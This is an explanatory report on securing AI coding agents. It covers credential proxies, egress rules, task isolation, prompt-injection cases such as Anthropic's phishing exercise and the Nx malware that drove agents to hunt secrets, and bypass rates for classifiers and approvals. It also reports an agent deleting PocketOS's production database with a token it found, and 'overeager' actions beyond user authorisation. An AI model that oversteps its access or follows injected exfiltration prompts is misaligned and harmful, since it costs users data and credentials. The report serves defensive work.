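# Credential firewalls, outbound-only connections and task isolation for coding agents

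## What a coding agent can reach, and three ways to limit it

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software in a loop. It uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code, looks at the results, and continues until it finishes the task or gives up. The model itself only produces text. A separate program, the harness, calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its replies, and returns the results. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats the model's reply as a request rather than a decision, because the harness can refuse it. A session is one run of the agent, from instruction to result.

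Coding agents are useful because they can act on real machines, but this access also makes them a security problem. They read text and run code written by strangers, often unsupervised. An attacker who uses that text or code to take over a session can do whatever the session could do. Three controls limit the harm. A credential firewall keeps passwords, keys and tokens outside the agent's environment. Outbound-only connections, together with rules on where traffic may go, restrict network access. Task isolation gives each task its own environment. The open question is whether all three should be baseline controls, which apply by default unless someone justifies leaving them out.

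### One ordinary task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent clones the repository, installs the project's dependencies, runs the tests and pushes a branch with the fix. Because it runs on the developer's laptop without restrictions, it has the developer's access permissions (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026, *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*).

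Git needs a credential to clone a private repository, usually an SSH key in the user's home directory or an access token in a file. When Cursor's coding agent runs on a customer's own hardware, it uses whatever git credentials the machine already holds, according to the company's *Self-Hosted Machines* documentation. After the clone, the agent reads the README, the source comments and perhaps the issue text, any of which an outside contributor may have written. It can also read files far outside the project, and a sandbox, the restricted environment in which an agent's commands run, may limit this less than a user would expect. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, by default lets shell commands write only inside the working directory but read almost the entire computer, including the developer's other projects.

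Installing packages brings in code from many authors, and some packages run scripts during installation, with the agent's permissions. Credentials for publishing packages are often stored nearby. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports that its proposed runtime for coding agents has to deal with login files for the npm, Python and Rust registries, git, and a secrets vault.

The agent then runs the tests, which execute whatever code the repository and its packages contain. The tests inherit the environment variables of the process that started them, and developers commonly keep API keys there. They can also open configuration files that contain tokens and the directory where Amazon's command-line tools store cloud keys. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that sandboxed processes often inherit such secrets even when the task doesn't need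 them. On a cloud server, the tests can also request credentials for the machine's own identity from a local address. The network is usually open because tests often need a database or an outside service.

Pushing the branch requires a credential with write access. Unless someone has limited that credential to certain repositories, it will work for every repository the developer can write to.

The task needed only one repository, one or two package registries and permission to push one branch. The agent could reach more than this, as is common in practice. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that an audit of a fleet of healthcare agents found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user could read, and in the agents' own workspaces. Joshi built a harness and wrote down thirty design decisions with rules to test them. One rule is that login files stay hidden from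 every tool, but Joshi's own harness did not meet it.

### How a session becomes compromised

A compromised session is one in which an attacker, malicious code or the model's own error steers the agent's actions.

Attackers can steer an agent with text alone. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, written for the cloud company Vercel, give the example of an agent that is debugging a failing service. Among the ordinary errors in the log file is a note that the billing service has moved, with a "diagnostic" to run. The diagnostic sends the developer's SSH key and cloud credentials to a stranger's server. Log files are only one route. Joshi counts six kinds of input that a harness should treat as untrusted:

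- the model's own output
- tool results and web pages
- project files
- extensions
- text from other agents
- anything that starts work when nobody is there

A malicious package runs as soon as the agent installs or imports it, so training a model to resist injected instructions gives no protection at that point. Vyskočil and colleagues cite the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, as an attempt to steal the key that an agent uses to reach its model. They conclude that the key should be hidden even from the software that is supposed to use it.

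A model can also do serious damage with no attacker involved. In April 2026 an agent running in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found a Railway token on the user's disk and sent an authenticated delete request, which Railway's API at the time carried out immediately, with no way to undo it. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS's founder said the company had created the token only to manage custom domains and did not know it also allowed deletions. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and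 the outage lasted 30 hours. Early reports said the backups were also lost, but Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups it kept off site.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the causes a little differently, into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and outside attackers. The division hardly matters for limits on the environment, because a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a careless user, a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal, or an attacker.

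### The chance of failure and the size of the damage

Anthropic splits the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. As a formula:

risk = chance of failure × blast radius

The blast radius is the most damage a compromised session could do with its access. Because this is the worst case, multiplying it by the probability of a compromise gives an upper bound on the expected loss, which is good enough for comparing designs.

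Better models and better filters lower the chance of failure but do not bring it to zero. If one session in a thousand goes wrong and a company runs a thousand sessions a week, it should expect about one compromised session every week. How much damage that session does depends on its blast radius. Anthropic says that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the chance of failure, while the blast radius has grown because companies keep giving more capable agents more access. By May 2026, it was routine for Claude to have enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have refused to give it a year earlier.

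The two factors are linked. A tight boundary lets a team stop approving each action, which is much of its commercial appeal, but an unsupervised agent may well fail more often. Dropping approvals is therefore worthwhile only if the boundary actually contains those failures.

### Three kinds of damage and a control for each

An attacker who takes over a coding agent could do three kinds of damage. They could steal something to use later, such as credentials, move data in or out over the network, or reach other tasks.

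**Stolen credentials.** A thief who copies a key off the machine can use it from anywhere, even after the session ends, until someone notices and revokes it. A credential firewall prevents this by keeping the real credentials in a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network requests and adds credentials only to approved ones. The agent has either no credential or a worthless placeholder. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) states the idea as properties that a tester can check from inside the sandbox: running code cannot read the credential from its environment, its own request headers or the usual places on disk; the credential travels only to the service it belongs to; and the sandbox has no cloud identity of its own that could substitute for the stored credentials.

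The proxy protects only what someone has put behind it. Claude Code can now mask chosen credentials from sandboxed commands, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so those commands can still read any key the user forgets to name. The proxy also becomes a target. Anthropic's deployment guide lists LiteLLM, the software in the March attack, among the programs that can serve as the proxy.

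"Credential firewall" is not a settled term. OpenAI describes a credential broker, Ubl and Arora a secret injection proxy, *Caging the Agents* a credential proxy sidecar, *Aegis OS* "capability-scoped secret injection", and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* "vault-mediated execution". "Injection", which here is unrelated to prompt injection, can mean adding a secret to a request outside the sandbox, which keeps it from the agent. It can also mean placing a stored secret inside the sandbox, for instance as an environment variable, where OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can still read it. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* uses "agent firewall" for a different kind of tool, which scans an agent's traffic for secrets and redacts them.

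**Traffic in and out.** People often confuse the outbound-only rule, which controls who may start a network connection, with egress control, which limits where traffic may go.

The outbound-only rule matters most when the harness runs in a vendor's cloud and the commands run on a customer's machine. A process on that machine, called a worker, executes the commands and opens the connection to the harness. The arrangement is older than coding agents. AWS describes it for Deadline Cloud, a service that manages rendering machines. The worker hosts initiate all connections, so the customer need not allow any inbound ones. An outsider who scans the internet for open ports finds nothing to connect to. Instructions can still reach the worker because an open connection carries data both ways. Cursor, for example, sends its requests over the connection the worker opened.

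The outbound-only rule does nothing against data theft, because a compromised session that uploads a customer database to a stranger's server is making an outbound connection. Stopping the upload takes egress control, normally a list of allowed hosts with all others refused. A worker can be outbound-only and still have weak egress control. Cursor's workers, for example, need no inbound ports, and they upload screenshots and similar output to one Amazon storage address. If a customer's firewall can match only wildcard patterns, a pattern that covers this address also opens every other storage bucket in the region, according to Cursor's *Team Pools*. Cursor tells customers of its hosted agents not to use the wildcard, because it would give a prompt-injected agent a way to send data out.

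Egress control has to be combined with limits on file access. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys, and that without file limits, it could tamper with the system until it gained network access. An agent restricted to a short list of hosts can still send data to any of them.

An attack on one task can spread to others that run in the same environment. An agent may leave behind downloaded packages, scripts, cached credentials and source code, and an attacker who compromises a later task gets all of these. An attacker who compromised an earlier task may also have left code for a later one to run. NVIDIA describes how such leftovers build up in long-running sandboxes and recommends either using a new environment for each task or destroying and rebuilding environments on a regular schedule.

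Task isolation means giving each task its own files, credentials, network rules and lifetime, so that one task cannot affect another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents like OpenAI's Codex as running each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files and its own network restrictions. Cursor's team pools use a weaker arrangement, in which each worker is assigned to one agent at a time. This keeps agents from interfering with each other while they run, but an agent can find what the previous one left behind unless the customer rebuilds the machine in between.

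### With and without a sandbox, with and without secret injection

Many products offer a sandbox or secret injection but not both. The table follows Ubl and Arora's comparison of what each arrangement leaves exposed.

| | Credentials within the agent's reach | Credentials added by an outside proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **No sandbox** | Everything the user can reach, including every key | Files, other projects and the network; injected keys can't leave, but the agent can use them |
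| **Sandbox** | Everything inside the sandbox, including any key in it | Data inside the sandbox, and use of the injected keys while the session runs |

With neither protection, the log-file attack in the earlier example succeeds completely. Ubl and Arora wrote in February 2026 that many developers worked this way because the sandboxes in Claude Code and Cursor were often off by default.

Injection alone is the easiest improvement to add because it doesn't change how the agent runs. If the cloud key were behind the proxy, the diagnostic script in the log file would have no cloud key to send. But the script could still delete the developer's files or copy another project's source code.

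A sandbox alone protects the surrounding machine but not its own contents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that an agent under prompt injection has access to everything mounted in its container. If the harness runs in the same sandbox, code that the agent writes can steal the harness's credentials, so Ubl and Arora recommend separate machines for the two. A sandbox is rarely enough by itself, because even an ordinary bug fix ends with pushing a branch. Either the developer puts a git credential in the sandbox, where hostile code can take it, or something outside has to do the authenticated step.

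Combining the two closes that gap, and Ubl and Arora recommend the combination for production systems. A compromised session can still send requests through the proxy, which makes the proxy a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. The PocketOS deletion also involved misused authority rather than a stolen credential. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the agent from finding it, but a proxy that added the same token to every Railway request would still have let the deletion through. The token gave access to the whole account, though Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it. A token limited to a test environment could not have deleted the production database, whether the agent found it or a proxy added it.

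## Anthropic's phishing exercise: what approvals and model training can stop

Limiting the blast radius of a compromised session matters because approvals and model training can fail to prevent one. Neither helped in an internal phishing exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one setup step told Claude to read the file where Amazon's command-line tools store cloud keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 runs.

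The upload was an outbound connection, so an outbound-only rule would have allowed it. The exercise also came close to reaching other tasks. Staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team added a canary string, a unique marker for detecting whether anything had picked up the prompt. Giving each of those agents its own environment would not have kept the prompt from them, because they had legitimate access to the channel.

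Anthropic concludes that the only defenses that work in this situation are limits on the environment, such as egress controls that block the upload whatever the reason for it and file boundaries that keep the keys out of reach. A credential firewall would also have worked, since the file would have held nothing worth stealing. Any one of these controls would have stopped this prompt, so the exercise is stronger evidence for enforcing at least one of them than for requiring all three.

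The exercise was also small. Its 24 successes in 25 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 99%, and that rate applies to one prompt, which Anthropic repeated because it had already worked. The repeats tested only the model, and one employee falling for one email does not show how often employees would fall for it. Anthropic does not name the model or describe the permission settings in those runs.

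VPN Central's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation* describes a lab test by Varonis Threat Labs in which an OpenClaw agent emailed fake secrets to an outside Gmail account. They included cloud keys and the details needed to connect to a database and to log in over SSH. The comparison with Anthropic's exercise is rough, because the OpenClaw agent handled email rather than code and read the phishing message itself, whereas at Anthropic a person pasted the prompt in. The weakness is evidently not unique to Claude, but neither test shows how common it is.

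### Why checks on intent had nothing to detect

Anthropic's model-level defences compare what the agent does with what the user wants. This works against instructions hidden in a web page or a README, because the user never asked for those actions. In the exercise, however, the request came from the user. Anthropic calls this a direct prompt injection and says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

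Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, hands approvals to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. An injection probe scans tool results, such as files and web pages, for planted instructions before the agent reads them. The classifier then compares the agent's proposed action with the user's messages. It receives neither the tool results nor the agent's explanations, so neither a poisoned file nor a persuasive explanation from the agent can mislead it. If a file contains an instruction to upload the agent's environment variables, the classifier can block the upload because the user didn't ask for it.

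A pasted prompt bypasses both layers. The probe scans tool results, but the malicious text is in the user's message. The classifier treats the user's messages as what the user authorised, and they include the instruction to upload. The agent may also be able to read the key file without the classifier's approval, because auto mode doesn't send file-reading tool calls to the classifier.

Anthropic has since narrowed this gap. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) introduces "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve even at the user's request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside address. This rule suits the phishing prompt because it applies regardless of intent. But the classifier still has to detect that an action would send code or secrets out. In an earlier test of auto mode, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many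 of them disguised. An employee who trusts the email can also still switch out of auto mode.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code launched with a simple defence: it could read files freely but had to ask users before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw users paying less attention to these requests. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

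A high approval rate alone doesn't prove much, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which is more telling because it shows that they push back when they have something substantial to judge.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

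The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting a production database might well do better than 13.6%. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode when it published the result. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because companies want to use agents for long sessions.

Experienced users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new ones. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites another Anthropic study, which found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users still supervise, and they interrupt the agent more often than new users do, but they watch for it going off track instead of checking each step. That is a sensible way to catch a bad design decision, but it does little to stop a theft that takes one command.

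Many users have switched off some of the permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approves certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Adding an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%. Most routine commands no longer need approval because the sandbox confines writes to the project and blocks the network by default. The 84% figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining requests more carefully. In the phishing exercise, any approval request would have gone to the person the email had already fooled.

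### How often attacks get past the model

For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gives prompt injection figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

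1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

The measured figure is lower, perhaps because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed on 2% of attempts in 5% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts at every scenario would succeed at least once in only about 4.3% of them.

Rounding could explain the gap just as well. "About 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the same formula then gives between 4.9% and 13.9%, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the attempts were independent. Even with a result below 9.5%, making 100 attempts raised the attacker's chances roughly fiftyfold.

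Results for an older model show the uneven pattern more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100, a difference too large for rounding to explain.

Newer figures show that results depend heavily on the attacker. The table gives results for coding tasks from the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. In that card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks through practice.

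| Attacker | Without injection probes | With injection probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | 0.3% chance of success within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Shade, earlier version | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios broken | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios broken |
| Shade, stronger version | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios broken | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios broken |

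Anthropic considers the Shade tests deliberately favorable to the attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and allowed it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely know the target so well, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected.

All the stronger attacker's successes came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a separate safety classifier flags a request as related to hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the classifier was passing requests to a model that was easier to attack.

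Other tests had more encouraging results. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, it had developed its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones, which probably explains much of the difference from the Shade results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, though it also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

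Comparing companies is harder. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates changed with repeated attempts, and that Google gave no absolute rates by type of task for Gemini 3.

Auto mode is meant to catch dangerous actions that the model attempts anyway, whether or not an attacker is involved. Anthropic reports that it stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic measured this on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

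Later testing went better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### Limits that do not depend on the model's choices

Approvals, training and classifiers all depend on a person or a model judging an action correctly. Combining them sometimes helps only a little. In the study with paid testers, the classifier alone would have let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the human reviewers would have stopped only six of those.

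Anthropic recommends containing the environment first and steering the model second, because steering will always miss some attacks. A network rule that blocks connections to unknown hosts would have stopped the phishing upload in all 25 runs, however reasonable the request sounded.

Enforced limits fail too, usually because of a bug or a rule that allows too much. Data once left Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, through an address on its approved list. A limit can also fail if the procedure for lifting it is weak. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that a command can run unsandboxed because of a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval, which means that security again depends on the judgement the sandbox was supposed to replace.

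Defenders of approvals and classifiers can fairly reply that an outer boundary doesn't prevent harm inside it. An agent with legitimate access to a computing cluster can wreck it without breaking any network rule. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a cluster runs its programs) and from deleting training jobs that occupied hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode can also check whether a git push is going to a public or private repository, which a rule that allows the whole hosting site cannot do.

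Data from real use is consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own settings, so differences in the work may explain part of the gap.

Companies that use auto mode tend to combine it with fixed rules. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed three of Anthropic's customers. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands and use the classifier to screen the rest. At the software company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, although some of those blocks may have been false alarms. One Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when working on production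 systems and checks every action by hand, which Anthropic also recommends for high-stakes changes. The paid testers' attention faded quickly, so manual review is likely to work best when the sandbox has already removed the routine requests.

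## The Nx package attack: installed agents used to find credentials

In August 2025, attackers published infected versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The infected versions looked for coding agents on each machine and started them, with permission checks switched off, to search for secrets. The attack did not need anyone to enter a prompt, unlike Anthropic's phishing prompt six months later, which worked only because an employee pasted it into Claude Code.

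The attack became known as s1ngularity, after the names of the repositories that received the stolen data. Nx has about six million installs a week, according to the project's post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025).

### How the attackers got the publishing token

On 21 August the Nx team added an automated check of pull request titles. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and any outsider can open one. The check pasted the title into a shell script, so a command hidden in the title would run. Someone pointed this out on X that evening, and the team removed the check from the main branch the next day. The team thought this was enough because the check had no access to secrets, according to Nx's advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces.

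However, outdated branches still contained the check, and a pull request aimed at one of them ran it with a GitHub token that could write to the repository. On 24 August an attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title. The commands used the GitHub token to start the project's publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent the npm publishing token to an outside address.

The attacker used the npm token two days later. The first infected versions appeared at 6:32 pm Eastern time. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30 pm, but nobody on the team noticed until 9:58 pm. npm removed most of the infected versions at 10:44 pm, but two smaller packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning. The infected versions lacked the signed record of origin that recent Nx releases carry, but npm installs packages without one.

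### What the packages took and where it went

The infected packages contained a script that ran as soon as npm installed them. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, found that the script quit on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it copied the environment variables and the user's GitHub and npm tokens, and looked for SSH keys, configuration files and cryptocurrency wallets. It also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a terminal opens.

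The script then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there, encoded so lightly that anyone who found the repository could read it. If the script couldn't get a GitHub token from GitHub's command-line tool, it uploaded nothing. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attackers used GitHub to avoid setting up servers that investigators could trace.

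Some victims had no project that used Nx. Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, installed the latest version of Nx when the editor started, just to check the version number, so opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malware. The advisory also lists AI agents as a way a package can get installed without anyone choosing it.

Wiz and GitGuardian (2025) counted the damage separately. GitGuardian is a company that searches public code for leaked secrets. The second wave in the table is the attackers' later use of the stolen GitHub tokens.

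| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave: victims | More than 1,700 users | 1,346 repositories of stolen data, 1,079 of them containing secrets |
| First wave: secrets | More than 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Victims with a coding agent installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Second wave: private repositories made public | More than 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Second wave: secrets in those repositories | Thousands of valid credentials | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

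The first-wave figures agree fairly well, given that a victim who installed the package more than once could have several repositories. It is unclear why the second-wave counts differ so much. Both companies counted what reached GitHub, so the number of infected machines is probably higher.

### How well the agents searched

Malware that steals credentials normally carries its own list of places to search. The Nx script used such a list to find tokens, but it also checked for three coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It prompted any agent it found to list files that might hold secrets, then uploaded those files itself. Kurmi calls this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools in this way.

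The script started a new agent session under the user's login, so the attackers did not have to take over a running session, as they would with prompt injection. All three agents have a start-up option that turns off permission requests, and the script set it, so users had no chance to refuse.

Wiz examined data from more than a thousand victims and found that using installed agents to find credentials worked poorly, with failures at every stage. About half of the victims had no agent installed. Where an agent was installed, it often could not run, for example because the account had no credit left or because Claude Code required a one-time approval before it would skip its permission checks. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Many of the searches that did run covered only Nx's own folder and found the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

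Wiz concludes that the agents led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian reports similar figures. The malware tried to use an agent on 366 systems, and 95 of them (26%) produced the requested list. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, but Wiz's breakdown suggests that ordinary configuration problems also caused a large share.

The attackers rewrote the request during the evening, and Wiz found at least three versions. One told the agent that it was doing authorised penetration testing (security testing with the owner's permission). This wording led to more refusals.

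The agents' searches led to the theft of more than 20,000 files, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, a small share of the total. Most were keys for AI services and cloud platforms, which can do more damage than their number suggests. Still, the conventional part of the script did most of the harm. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, says the agent helped find GitHub and npm tokens in one case. But Kurmi's analysis shows that the script could get the GitHub token without an agent, by using GitHub's command-line tool to print it.

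Gemini's default restriction to the project folder, an enforced limit, stopped almost a quarter of its runs, even though the malware had switched off permission requests. Claude's refusals stopped a similar share of its runs, but they depended on how the attacker phrased the request.

### Tokens that outlived the infection

GitHub hid the repositories of stolen data on the morning of 27 August, less than eleven hours after the first infected release. Hiding them did not disable the tokens inside, which anyone could have copied by then. Wiz tested the leaked GitHub tokens and found almost 90% still valid a day later and almost 80% on the evening of 29 August. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. When Wiz published its analysis, more than 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked.

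The second wave began on 28 August, more than a day after the npm packages were removed. Attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. These repositories contained more secrets, many of which had probably never been on an infected machine. By GitGuardian's counts, the second wave exposed about ten times as many valid secrets as the first. Three days later, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from one organization.

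Many victims did not know they needed to revoke credentials. The malware left its traces in employees' personal GitHub accounts, which their employers don't monitor. Wiz contacted more than 50 badly affected organizations, and the vast majority had not heard of the problem.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the attack on one company. An employee opened an editor with the Nx Console extension, and the malware took the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, an attacker used that access to extract the credentials of a GitHub service account, an account for automated jobs. The company had set up Amazon's cloud to trust its GitHub workflows, so the service account could request temporary cloud credentials. These credentials allowed the attacker to create a new role with full administrator rights.

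All this took less than 72 hours. The attacker then copied files from the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and made its internal repositories public. The cloud credentials were short-lived, as is usually advised, but this gave little protection because the attacker could request them through the stolen GitHub access. Google Cloud blames the role's excessive permissions and recommends short-lived GitHub tokens that work only for specific repositories.

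### What each control would have changed

The npm publishing token was stolen because of weak isolation, without the use of a coding agent. The title check had no direct access to the token, but it could start the workflow that held it. If an outside proxy had held the token, the altered script could not have sent it away, though it might have been able to publish through the proxy while the workflow ran. Nx has since replaced npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a specified workflow without a stored token, and a team member now has to approve each release. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a weakness in trusted publishing that exposed packages with ten million downloads.

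None of the three controls would have stopped the script from running during installation, but simpler measures could have. Google Cloud recommends package managers that block installation scripts. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects package versions less than two days old, which could have blocked the infected versions of Nx because they were all removed within twelve hours.

The controls around an agent could have made a large difference to the search for secrets, but only if the package had been installed inside a sandbox that contained no real keys and could not read any.

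The first condition fails if a developer lets an agent work in a sandbox but installs packages in an ordinary terminal, or uses an editor extension that installs them in the background. Either way, the script runs with the developer's full access, and the agent's sandbox doesn't protect against it. The second condition fails if the sandbox can read the home directory, as Claude Code's can by default, or if the project folder contains a configuration file with a working key.

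Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, argues that the Nx script would have found no credentials inside it. The agent can see only the project folder, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credentials. Docker bases this argument on the product's documentation and a check of one environment variable, and does not report running the malware. The argument also holds only if the project folder contains no keys, yet Docker itself describes agents reading API keys from configuration files in the project.

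Moving keys from plain files into the operating system's keychain or a password manager, as Google Cloud also recommends, gives limited protection if the malware runs outside the sandbox. GitHub's command-line tool will print its token on request wherever the token is stored. In a later attack on Nx Console, the malware queried the password manager 1Password through its command-line tool.

An outbound-only rule would have allowed the upload, as in the phishing exercise. A list of allowed hosts would probably have allowed it too, because the data went to GitHub's ordinary API address, which many coding agents need. When Kurmi installed an infected version under StepSecurity's monitoring tool, the tool flagged the calls to GitHub as abnormal, because installing a package shouldn't require them. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the package registry during installation, and to GitHub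 only afterwards, would have blocked the upload.

The script checked the GitHub token's format before uploading, so a credential firewall would have stopped the script as written if the placeholder didn't look like a GitHub token. An attacker could easily drop that check. The script would then send the placeholder to GitHub, the proxy would replace it with the real token, and GitHub would create the public repository. The stolen data would contain no keys but could include the project's source code. To prevent this, the real token must not have permission to create repositories. Even then, the script could push data to a repository the token can write to, which would leak the data if that repository is public.

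A credential firewall would have helped most against the later use of the stolen tokens, because the attackers would have had no working token from that sandbox to use on 28 August. Task isolation would not have replaced this protection, because deleting the sandbox after the task removes the altered terminal start-up files but not the attackers' copy of a token.

### Later attacks

The clearest repeat of the Nx attack came in February 2026, in an editor extension for the Trivy security scanner. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353* records that version 1.8.12 used local coding agents to collect and send out sensitive information. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) adds that the attackers refined the code in the next version, which, like the Nx malware, tried to publish what it found through a GitHub repository. Van der Zee and Burckhardt report in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX* that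 the extension also started the agents with highly permissive settings.

Endor Labs describes a variation in which npm packages added a malicious tool server to Claude Code, Cursor and other agents. The server used prompt injection to make the agent read and send out SSH and cloud keys. The malware relied on sessions the user started instead of starting its own.

Most of the other attacks searched for secrets without an agent's help, perhaps because agents had proved unreliable, and the agents' own credentials were among their targets. In April 2026 an infected version of the Bitwarden password manager's command-line tool was on npm for 93 minutes, and *Malware Now Hunts AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that one of its modules collected the credentials of six coding agents. By September the Shai-Hulud worm, malware that spreads from package to package, was checking 469 locations for credentials,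 including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

Nx was attacked again in May 2026. *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) describes how an attacker used a contributor's stolen GitHub token to publish an infected version of Nx Console. Hsu's *Postmortem* traces the token's theft to an earlier attack on the TanStack packages. The infected version was on Microsoft's marketplace for less than 20 minutes, but Corgea (2026) reports that Nx later counted about 6,000 activations. This malware searched for credentials itself and also read Claude Code's settings.

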